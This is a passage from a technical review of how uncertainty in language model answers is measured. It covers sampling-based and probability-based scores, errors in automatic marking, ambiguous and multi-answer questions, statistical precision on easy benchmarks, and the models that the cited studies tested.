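An uncertainty measure that works on familiar material may fail on facts the model has never seen. In *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) tested 12 methods on Llama-2-7b-chat with familiar and unfamiliar questions. The familiar questions came from CoQA and from bAbIQA, which covers the locations of characters in short stories. The unfamiliar questions came from ALCUNA and were about invented organisms, which cannot appear in the training data.

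The paper concludes that information-based measures work best on familiar questions, and that P(True) and density-based measures work better on unfamiliar ones. Its own human marks contradict the second part. The table gives PRRs on ALCUNA when people marked the answers and when two language models, Gemma and Vicuna, did so:

| Method | People | Gemma | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.71 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
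| Perplexity | 0.66 | −0.10 | −0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| MSP | 0.51 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.75 |

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on Gemma to mark answers, and considered its marks close to human ones. The density-based Mahalanobis distance ranked first with Gemma's marks, but mean token entropy ranked first with human marks on a sample of 600 answers, where P(True) was among the three weakest methods. Even with Gemma's marks, P(True) improved only in rank, from tenth of 12 methods on CoQA to sixth on ALCUNA, while its PRR fell from 0.14 to −0.03.

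The marking rule may have helped information-based measures. The model was instructed to reply "I don't know" if it did not know an answer, and that reply received the highest quality score. A model that often uses this stock phrase will probably give its tokens high probabilities, so mean token entropy could do well partly by separating refusals from invented answers. That would be useful in practice, but it differs from finding errors among the answers a model attempts. The study tested only one unfamiliar dataset and one older model, so it only weakly supports any general rule about unfamiliar questions.

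### Deciding when two answers agree

Sampling-based measures can only be as good as their method of comparing answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that this comparison limits current methods more than the formula that turns similarities into a score. They tested common comparison tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers.

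General sentence encoders, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact. They capture the topic of a sentence more than the fact it states. NLI models, which check whether one statement implies another, made the opposite error. They gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers of different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. A short answer may not imply everything in a longer one.

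The researchers trained an encoder to test two answers for factual equivalence, meaning that both give the same fact in reply to the question. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had a larger model mark them right or wrong. For each question, they used pairs of right answers as examples of equivalence, and pairs of one right and one wrong answer as examples of difference. The encoder reads the question with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters.

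They then put the encoder into existing measures and tested them on 18 combinations of model and dataset, nine with text questions and nine with questions about images. AUROC improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. Semantic entropy's average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and the best measure with the new encoder averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best without it. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy rose from 0.58 to 0.84. Errors in comparing the meanings of answers may therefore help explain why semantic entropy did worse than MSP in the tests by Vashurin and colleagues, which also used an NLI model.

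The training examples never include two different wrong answers, so if a model guesses "Madrid" once and "Rome" once, the encoder has not been directly trained to tell them apart. The good AUROCs suggest that this is not a serious problem on these datasets. The study shows that better comparisons improve sampling-based measures, but it did not test MSP, so it does not show that the improved measures are worth the extra computation.

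### The cost of sampling and repeated mistakes

If a reasoning model writes 3,000 tokens per answer, ten samples take 30,000 tokens. Comparing the answers also takes time when an NLI model reads every pair. With 20 answers, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for the NLI comparisons and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for their encoder, which reads each answer only once.

For short answers, the benefit of sampling several responses is often too small to justify it. In Wang and Zhang's tests, a distribution over answers stated in a single reply ranked answers almost as well as agreement between five samples. Sampling is easier to justify for long reasoning, where answer frequency was the only one of the four methods tested by Müller and colleagues that was reliably calibrated. But counting answers requires a way to tell whether two of them match, which is simple for numbers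 and much harder for open-ended explanations.

Sampling more answers cannot reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers get the same scores as ten identical right ones. Comparing the answers more accurately doesn't help either, since the encoder by Hoche and colleagues correctly groups repeated wrong answers together.

Suppose all the samples agree for 80% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. In 24% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the samples agree fully for both, so they tie. In another 6%, the samples agree fully only for the wrong answer, so agreement ranks the pair incorrectly. The AUROC of agreement is therefore at most 0.82, even if it ranks all the remaining pairs correctly. Token probabilities might separate some of the tied answers, but CoCoA would lose these differences because it multiplies the MSP uncertainty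 by a disagreement of zero. A hybrid that adds the two scores would keep the differences, but this would help only if the model gave its repeated mistakes lower probabilities than its right answers.

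## Errors in marking answers right or wrong

*Position* (2026), a critique of current evaluation methods, points out that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. Benchmarks therefore check uncertainty scores against whether the answers are correct. For free-text answers, the correctness label is itself an estimate, and mistakes in the labels affect every metric.

Researchers rarely check how accurately answers are marked. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to early 2026 on uncertainty in text generation. Only six used human marks. Of the 61 that marked answers automatically, 14 compared those marks with human ones.

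### Ways of marking

Exact match accepts an answer only if its text is the same as the key. Word-overlap measures are more flexible. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Its recall is the share of the key's words in that sequence, and its precision is the share of the answer's words. The F1 version combines the two:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (words in the answer + words in the key)

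An answer counts as right if the result reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. These four constructed answers show what can go wrong:

| Key | Answer | Truth | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | Right | Wrong | 0.29 | 1 |
| Canberra | It is Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra | Wrong | Wrong | 0.29 | 1 |
| The museum is open on Mondays | The museum is not open on Mondays | Wrong | Wrong | 0.92 | 1 |
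| The museum is open on Mondays | Yes, visitors can go every weekday | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Exact match rejects both right answers. ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5 also rejects them, and it accepts the answer that differs from the key only by the word "not". Recall ignores the length of the answer, so it accepts the full sentence about Canberra but also the list of three cities.

Scoring software can also introduce errors. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of consecutive words, and BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* reports that the standard implementations return zero if either the answer or the reference answer has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in common question sets have only one or two words, so even a perfect answer can score zero.

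Learned scorers are designed to compare meanings. Some compare the two texts with a general sentence encoder, which can miss a negation. AlignScore, which Vashurin and colleagues used, is more likely to detect one because it is trained on tasks such as natural language inference and fact verification. Its quality varies with the material. In *PeerQA* (2025), a set of questions from scientific peer reviews, its scores had a correlation of only 0.449 with human ratings of 100 answers.

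The most common marking method in Ilia and Aziz's survey is to use a language model as a judge. The judge reads the question, the answer key and the model's answer, then decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It can handle both paraphrase and negation, but its verdict may change with the prompt, with the judge model, or from one run to the next. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which automatic marking was sometimes only 85% accurate on popular datasets. Newer judges do better. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with human marks on about 97% of 150 answers.

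Even a perfect judge will mark some answers wrongly if the answer key contains errors. *Addressing Pitfalls* inspected the 15 TriviaQA answers on which its judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. For example, one question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its key is "(Wild) at", evidently a garbled "wild cat".

The choice of marking method can change a model's apparent accuracy more than the apparent quality of an uncertainty score. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) marked answers to the same 790 questions in two ways. Word overlap marked 25.9% of them correct and left 36.5% undecided, while a small Llama judge marked 54.6% correct. The AUROC of the paper's main uncertainty score changed only from 0.571 to 0.599, which is within the margin of error.

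### Random errors

Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and an uncertainty score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. A judge then marks seven of the right answers wrong, at random. Now 63 answers are marked right and 37 are marked wrong, which makes 63 × 37 = 2,331 pairs. In 1,890 of these pairs, the answer marked wrong is wrong, and the score orders them all correctly. In the other 441, both answers are right, so on average the score's order matches the labels in half of them. The measured AUROC is (1,890 + 220.5) / 2,331, or about 0.91.

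The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. If the judge instead accepts seven of the wrong answers, the measured AUROC is about 0.95. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a general formula, which simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (r + w − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here r is the share of answers marked right that are actually right, and w is the share of answers marked wrong that are actually wrong. In the first example, r is 1 and w is 30/37.

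According to this formula, a judge's errors can lower the measured AUROC most when the model is nearly always right. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge errs at random on 3.4% of answers, about the rate in *DocScope*, the judge will reject about 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so 40% of the answers marked wrong will be right. An uncertainty score that perfectly separated right from wrong answers would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.80, compared with 0.97 if the model were right half the time.

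Random marking errors shrink the distance of every score's AUROC from 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough answers the ranking of the scores stays the same. In the first example, two scores with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would come out at about 0.74 and 0.70, and sampling noise could more easily hide the smaller gap. The errors affect calibration differently, by changing the measured accuracy. If the model's average confidence were 70%, matching its true accuracy, the seven rejected answers would cut its measured accuracy to 63% and produce an ECE of at least 0.07.

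### Errors linked to the uncertainty score

The formula fails when the judge's errors depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. If the seven right answers that the judge marked wrong are the ones with the lowest confidence, they still rank below the other right answers, so the measured AUROC stays at 1. If they are the ones with the highest confidence, it falls to 0.81. Two equally good uncertainty scores can therefore have very different measured AUROCs under the same judge.

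Santilli and colleagues identify answer length as one factor that affects both the confidence score and the marking. Maximum sequence probability (MSP) falls as an answer gets longer, and so does ROUGE-L F1 when the reference answer is short. A long correct answer then gets low confidence and is marked wrong, so the benchmark credits MSP with detecting an error that the model didn't make.

To test this, they had four models of about 7 billion parameters answer in one brief but complete sentence each question from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. They compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of marking answers, and included scores that only counted the tokens or characters in an answer. Length alone was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when they were marked by AlignScore or a language model judge.

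Four people marked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. AlignScore and the judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed most closely with their marks. Agreement for ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets. Asking for a full sentence probably made the length problem worse than it would be for one- or two-word answers.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated the rank of sequence probability in the first LM-Polygraph paper, from 2023. The free-text results in the later benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues are more trustworthy because it used AlignScore, which showed no such bias in these tests. Other factors that affect both uncertainty scores and marking are harder to spot. Unusual words, for example, could make a model less certain of an answer and also reduce the answer's overlap with the key.

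A researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing the marker that suits it. In *Addressing Pitfalls*, perplexity was among the three best methods in 12.5% of question-answering tests when the marks were averaged over judges, and in 44.4% when the researchers picked the marker that suited it best. Changing only the threshold can also make a method look better. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to rank six methods that need access to the model's probabilities or internal states on QASC, a set of science questions. The probability of the whole answer came third with a threshold of 0.5, fifth with 0.7 and first with 0.9.

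### How poor judges change the ranking

Ilia and Aziz used human marks as the reference to measure the effect of judge quality. Four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of which were ambiguous. One person marked every answer. A second person marked the answers for two of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and agreed well with the first, though less on the ambiguous questions.

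They then marked the same answers automatically, using exact match, several overlap and similarity measures at different thresholds, and two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each of these judges by F1, which here combines the share of its "right" marks that were correct with the share of right answers it marked as right. Good judges had an F1 above 0.7 and bad ones below 0.3.

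For each combination, they ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC under human marks and followed the best and the worst of them under the automatic marks. The table averages their results over the 12 combinations, or 11 for medium judges:

| Source of marks | AUROC of best score | Rank of best score | AUROC of worst score | Rank of worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 1 | 0.58 | 7 |
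| Good judges | 0.74 | 1.7 | 0.58 | 6.2 |
| Medium judges | 0.69 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 4.9 |
| Bad judges | 0.65 | 4.4 | 0.70 | 4.1 |

When bad judges mark the answers, the worst uncertainty score looks better than the best one. Part of this reversal is built into the comparison, since a score picked for ranking first can only fall in rank and one picked for ranking last can only rise. Random marking errors would also pull a good score's AUROC towards 0.5, but they could not raise a weak score's AUROC far above its true value. Such a rise occurred with Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, where predictive entropy, which estimates the spread of the model's answers from samples, had an AUROC of 0.67 with human marks and an average of 0.96 with bad judges.

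The errors also favoured some kinds of score over others. Stated confidence was the best score in three of the 12 combinations, and bad judges lowered its AUROC by 0.19 to 0.31. In the three combinations where a token probability was best, bad judges raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.15. Length could explain this, because strict word-overlap measures mark mainly short answers as correct, and short answers tend to have high probabilities. Ilia and Aziz did not isolate length as the cause, and the pattern comes from only six combinations, but it suggests that free-text studies with strict word-overlap marking may underestimate how well stated confidence performs relative to probabilities.

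Some judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 reproduced the human ranking of uncertainty scores much better than others, so a high F1 does not guarantee a reliable ranking. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was one of the three best judges by F1. Its errors seemed to penalise stated confidence more than the two language models' errors did, while GPT-5.4-mini's errors seemed to penalise sequence probability more.

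### Models that mark their own answers

Xia and colleagues used one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to write the answers, rate its confidence in them and mark them. This is less circular than it sounds, because the marking prompt included the answer key and the model only had to compare two answers, without recalling the fact itself. In Ilia and Aziz's tests, the same model was among the three best judges of its own TriviaQA answers.

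If the model tends to judge a certain kind of wrong answer correct, it may give such an answer a high P(True) and then mark it correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model for both tasks could inflate a method's results, although they expect the effect to be limited because judges of this kind make few errors.

Accepting wrong answers would matter most on a hard dataset such as SimpleQA. If 100 of the model's 2,000 answers were right and the judge accepted 3% of the rest, then 57 of the 157 answers marked right, more than a third, would be wrong. Letting the model mark its own answers may have helped stated confidence and P(True) lead on this dataset. Re-marking the same answers with a judge from another model family could test this.

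### Exact labels without a judge

Liu and colleagues propose to avoid marking errors by using multiple-choice questions, where the answer key shows which option is right. Their method, MCQA-Eval, removes the options from the prompt and asks the question as if it required a free-text answer. It then inserts each option in turn as though the model had written it, and computes a confidence score for that option.

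A token-probability method uses the probabilities of the option's tokens in that position. For a sampling-based method, the model answers the question several times, and the method then compares each option with those answers. Liu and colleagues then compute the AUROC over the inserted options.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 confidence measures on four models and five datasets. With a threshold of 0.9, the six white-box methods ranked in the same order on QASC as they did under GPT-4o-mini's marks, and the order of the six sampling-based methods differed by only one swap. The orders were different at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know which threshold is most reliable. The agreement at 0.9 shows that the method gives plausible rankings but does not establish that they are correct.

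MCQA-Eval uses the options supplied with multiple-choice questions instead of the model's own answers. A model might never write those options, and its typical mistakes may be harder to detect than the wrong options that question writers invent. Classifiers trained on a model's internal states may also work less well on inserted text. The method cannot test measures of question-level uncertainty, such as entropy, because they give every option of a question the same value. It also does not remove the influence of length on MSP. Liu and colleagues present it as an addition to ordinary tests rather than a replacement.

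Another approach keeps the model's own text but restricts the tasks. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, built a benchmark called SALT from problems with a single long answer that a program can work out in advance. In a matrix multiplication, for example, SALT checks every number against the true value. They tested more than 50 models and found that confidence often failed to distinguish correct individual items from incorrect ones, even when it could do so for whole lines. The tasks leave no freedom of wording, which makes the labels exact but means the results may not carry over to ordinary factual questions.

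Tasks with exact checks can also show how far to trust judge models. *Addressing Pitfalls* used COLLIE, which asks for text that meets set constraints, such as a required structure, and a program can check the result. Most judge models ranked the uncertainty methods differently from the exact check. Only the largest, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close to its ranking. The usual prompt asks whether an answer means the same as the reference, but a valid text could look nothing like the reference.

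### Reducing and reporting the errors

Human marking remains the standard for checking the other methods, but it is slow, and people disagree, especially about ambiguous questions. A common compromise is to have people mark a sample and a judge model mark the rest.

Using several judges can reduce the influence of any one of them. *Addressing Pitfalls* recommends computing the AUROC separately with each judge's marks and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Four judges roughly halved it, and there was little gain beyond ten. However, these figures come from drawing judges at random from a fixed pool, and four such draws always halve the spread. They show how quickly the average stabilises, but not whether it is accurate. If all the judges favour short answers, averaging won't remove that bias.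 Keeping only the answers on which the judges agree is also a problem, because those answers are probably easier than the rest.

Researchers can also measure a judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a human-marked sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The corrected accuracy is:

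corrected accuracy = (share marked right + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 70 right answers, the judge accepted 63 of them and rejected all the wrong ones, so its sensitivity was 0.9 and its specificity 1. The formula gives 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.70, the true accuracy. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-marked answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 in one of their cases.

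A judge may make different errors on different models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and to justify applying the same correction to several models. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

These corrections apply to accuracy. AUROC also depends on which answers the judge marks incorrectly, and sensitivity and specificity do not capture that. Ilia and Aziz recommend checking the judge directly by ranking the uncertainty scores on a sample twice, once with human marks and once with the judge's. They found that 100 answers were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. A sample of that size is too small to separate uncertainty scores with similar AUROCs, because an AUROC of 0.8 measured on 70 right and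 30 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.05.

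## Ambiguous questions, easy questions and the models tested

Even with perfect marking, a benchmark's results depend on its questions and on the models that answer them. Most of the datasets described so far accept only one answer as right, so researchers treat variation in a model's answers as a sign of ignorance. Answers can also vary because a question has several right answers. For example, if a user asks for an example of a renewable energy source and the model gives solar, wind, hydroelectric and geothermal power a probability of 0.25 each, its maximum sequence probability (MSP) is only 0.25, although every answer it might give is right.

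Ambiguous questions also occur in datasets that are supposed to have one right answer. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. Their own experiments used labels from a Qwen model, which must have labelled nearly half the questions ambiguous, because Qwen3-14B answered 75.9% of those labelled unambiguous correctly, 67.5% of those labelled ambiguous and 71.9% overall. The estimate depends on how strictly the labeller defines ambiguity.

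### The MAQA dataset

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) built *MAQA*, a dataset of 2,042 questions that each have several right answers. It has 642 questions on general knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on commonsense reasoning. A typical question asks for the judges in the first season of a television show. Each commonsense question lists 5 to 15 yes/no questions and asks which have the answer "yes".

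The researchers compared MAQA with single-answer datasets on similar subjects. For the information-based measures they used the first token of each answer. For response consistency, a sampling-based measure, they compared five replies to the same question. These are the average AUROCs:

| Measure | Single-answer questions | MAQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.619 | 0.578 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.616 | 0.575 |
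| Entropy | 0.664 | 0.612 |
| Stated confidence | 0.624 | 0.594 |
| Response consistency | 0.787 | 0.781 |

The first three rows average six models and the last two average five. Only three models appear in both groups, so small differences between the groups mean little. Entropy did better than the highest token probability almost entirely because of the two Mistral models. Stated confidence mostly stayed above 80% on both kinds of question.

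Consistency probably still worked because the models were prompted to give all the right answers. A model that answers correctly lists the same three judges every time, so its replies agree however many right answers there are. The result doesn't show that consistency would work if a user asked for just one answer. The single-answer questions also came from different datasets, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the changes.

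Ambiguous wording had a smaller effect than a request for several answers. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.810 on single-answer questions to 0.701 on MAQA's general-knowledge questions. On AmbigQA, where many questions have more than one interpretation, it fell only from 0.786 to 0.762. Yang, Yoo and Lee explain that models usually choose one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer it.

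### Three versions of the same question

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, removed the difference in subject matter by writing three versions of each question. They used GPT-5 to rewrite MAQA questions, and people checked the results. The first version has one right answer. The second asks for any one of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail that the first needs, so the model should ask for clarification. This gave 539 sets of three, or 1,617 questions.

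They tested 16 uncertainty methods on four models with public weights and on GPT-4.1. The table gives average prediction rejection ratios (PRRs) for rejection rates up to 75%. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to those close in meaning to the model's main answer.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three versions |
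|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| DegMat | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Stated confidence performed slightly better than sequence probability on questions with one right answer, but much worse on questions with several. A benchmark with only single-answer questions would therefore favour stated confidence in this comparison.

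The averages hide large differences between models. On the three smaller models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the score for sequence probability fell only from 0.57 to 0.53 when there were several right answers. The five-model averages in the table imply that it fell from about 0.60 to 0.24 on the other two, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Larger models may have learned more of the right answers and so divide their probability among more of them. Goloburda and colleagues report that stated confidence remained competitive on GPT-4.1 but collapsed on Llama 3.3 70B, so that one model accounts for much of the fall in its average score.

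On ambiguous questions, the models made the opposite error, usually picking one interpretation and answering with apparent confidence instead of asking for clarification. The three smaller models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of these questions. These replies had lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers, so a threshold designed to catch errors would often miss them. Stated confidence was the best method here on Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that some models can detect a missing detail even when they don't mention it.

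### One number for several kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a model divides its answers evenly between two candidates on each of three questions. The first question has only one correct candidate, which the model lacks the information to identify. Both candidates are correct for the second, and each is correct under a different reading of the third. Every candidate has an answer frequency of 0.5, but a system should look up the answer to the first question, give either answer to the second, and ask the user which reading of the third they meant.

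Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved a general version of this problem. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

Total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p), where KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log(p* / p)

The entropy H(p*) comes from the question having several right answers. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and represents missing knowledge. When there is only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer.

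The proof shows that p alone does not determine how much knowledge is missing. If p* equals p, the divergence is zero. But with K possible answers, at least one has a probability of 1/K or less under p. If that answer is the only right one, the divergence is at least log K. Any score calculated from p has the same value in both cases. The proof covers MSP, entropy and agreement between samples. It does not cover stated confidence, which the researchers did not test and which a model could in principle base on other information.

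To test the other methods, they estimated p* for 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords. For example, the estimates for the three components of the "fire triangle" were 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. They then measured how well each score ranked questions by KL divergence, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, as with AUROC. Averaged over six models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 on TriviaQA, 0.61 on the AmbigQA questions and 0.55 on the MAQA questions. MSP scored 0.75, 0.60 and 0.53.

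The scores may still find wrong answers despite these near-chance results. Suppose a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle and gives oxygen a probability of 0.98 and heat and fuel 0.01 each. Its KL divergence is about 2.2 nats, which counts as a serious lack of knowledge, but all three answers are right and a user has no reason to distrust them. The frequencies are also a questionable standard, since how often Wikipedia mentions a fact does not measure how true it is. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

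Another approach is to compute a separate score for each source of uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* varies one part of the process at a time and measures the semantic entropy of the answers. Five paraphrases of the question test for ambiguous input, five versions of the model with slightly different additional training test for missing knowledge, and five samples test for randomness in decoding. These are the AUROCs for predicting errors on TriviaQA:

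| Model | Paraphrases | Versions of the model | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |

The score meant to detect missing knowledge was no better than chance on a test of factual knowledge, so the method did not separate the sources of uncertainty as intended. Paraphrases are a weak test of ambiguity, because a good paraphrase keeps the ambiguity of the original. If the model's answers always reflect the same interpretation, they will agree and the question will seem clear. On GSM8K, all three scores had expected calibration errors above 0.8, which suggests a problem in marking or grouping the worked solutions.

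Staliūnaitė and colleagues kept a single final score but adjusted it for ambiguity. They trained a small network to predict errors from existing uncertainty scores, and a second to predict whether a question is ambiguous. On TriviaQA, adding the predicted ambiguity raised the PRR of semantic entropy for Qwen3-14B from 0.641 to 0.761, and the PRR of six combined scores from 0.787 to 0.813.

Ambiguity probably does not explain these gains. Replacing the predictions with the actual ambiguity labels raised the PRR of semantic entropy only to about 0.67 and left the PRR of the six combined scores almost unchanged, at 0.788 at best. The predictions were also poor, with an AUROC of 0.62. The researchers suggest that a graded prediction is more useful than a yes/no label. The predictor may instead have picked up other signs of error, for example from the model's internal states, which are among its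 features.

### Few errors on easy tests

A model that answers 97% of 500 questions correctly makes only 15 errors. AUROC compares each wrong answer with each right one, which gives 7,275 pairs, but they all reuse the same 15 wrong answers. One unusual error therefore affects 485 pairs.

For a score with no ability to rank answers and no ties, the standard error of AUROC with R right and W wrong answers is:

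SE = √((R + W + 1) / (12 × R × W))

The table applies this formula to 500 questions. The last column gives the approximate standard error for a score with a true AUROC of 0.75, assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Standard error at AUROC 0.5 | Standard error at AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
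| 80% | 100 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 90% | 50 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| 97% | 15 | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

At 97% accuracy, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.87. Most of the differences between methods in earlier sections are smaller than that. Testing two scores on the same answers makes the comparison more precise, because both are evaluated on the same wrong answers. If their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so even a gap of 0.10 could be due to chance. Collecting 100 wrong answers at this accuracy would take more than 3,300 questions.

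In Wang and Zhang's tests, GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of 500 CoQA questions correctly, which leaves 18 errors. If the answer key or the judge were wrong on 1% of the questions, up to five of the 18 answers marked wrong might be correct.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, an extreme case in which Qwen3-14B got 92 of 100 right. Semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.09 on its own. Adding predicted ambiguity changed this to 0.53 with one method and −0.55 with another. Using the actual ambiguity labels raised it above 0.95, but only because the answer key accepted both "yes" and "no" for ambiguous questions. The model could not get those wrong, so all eight errors fell among the 18 or so unambiguous questions.

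*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that error bars based on the central limit theorem, which assumes a large sample, are usually much too narrow on small benchmarks. It recommends against using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Error bars for AUROC can have the same problem even on a large benchmark if the model answers few questions incorrectly.

Harder questions produce more errors, but if they are too hard, the model gets too few right to estimate AUROC precisely. The formula treats right and wrong answers symmetrically, so AUROC is as imprecise for a model that gets 15 of 500 questions right as for one that gets 15 wrong. A dataset that suits a small model may therefore be too easy for a large one.

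### Models behind the comparisons

The main comparisons between stated confidence and other scores used these models:

| Study | Models | Size | Type | Newest model from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models, Llama 2 | 70B, others undisclosed | Chat | 2023 |
| Vashurin and colleagues, 2024 | Mistral, Stable LM 2, GPT-4o-mini | 7B, 12B, undisclosed | Base, instruction-tuned | 2024 |
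| Xia and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 | 8B | Instruction-tuned | 2024 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.2 | 3B | Instruction-tuned | 2024 |
| Tao and colleagues, 2025 | 80 models | 0.6B to hundreds of billions | All types | 2025 |
| Proskurina and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | 7B to 8B | Base, instruction-tuned | 2024 |
| Müller and colleagues, 2026 | 18 models | 8B to 120B | All types | 2025 |
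| Wang and Zhang, 2026 | Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini | 4B, 30B, larger | Reasoning | 2025 |
| Goloburda and colleagues, 2026 | Llama, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4.1 | 8B to 70B, undisclosed | Instruction-tuned | 2025 |

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Most of the models tested are small, partly because researchers can run them cheaply and read all their probabilities. Stated confidence seems to work better on larger models. On single-answer questions, Goloburda and colleagues measured its PRR at 0.427 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.855 on GPT-4.1. A comparison that covers only small models could therefore underestimate how well stated confidence works on large ones.

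Reasoning models are also under-represented. Wang and Zhang tested four but left out all methods that need token probabilities. The most direct evidence on both kinds of score comes from Tao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3's reasoning mode, but this evidence covers only one family of models.

### Access to token probabilities

Researchers can compute information-based measures for a commercial model only if the provider returns token probabilities. OpenAI returned them for GPT-4.1, since Goloburda and colleagues include that model in their averages for sequence probability. Tao and colleagues had no usable probabilities for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The 2025 study of ChatGPT's research ratings reported that Google's Gemini did not offer token probabilities, but Tao and colleagues give probability scores for Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, so access may have depended on the service or the version.

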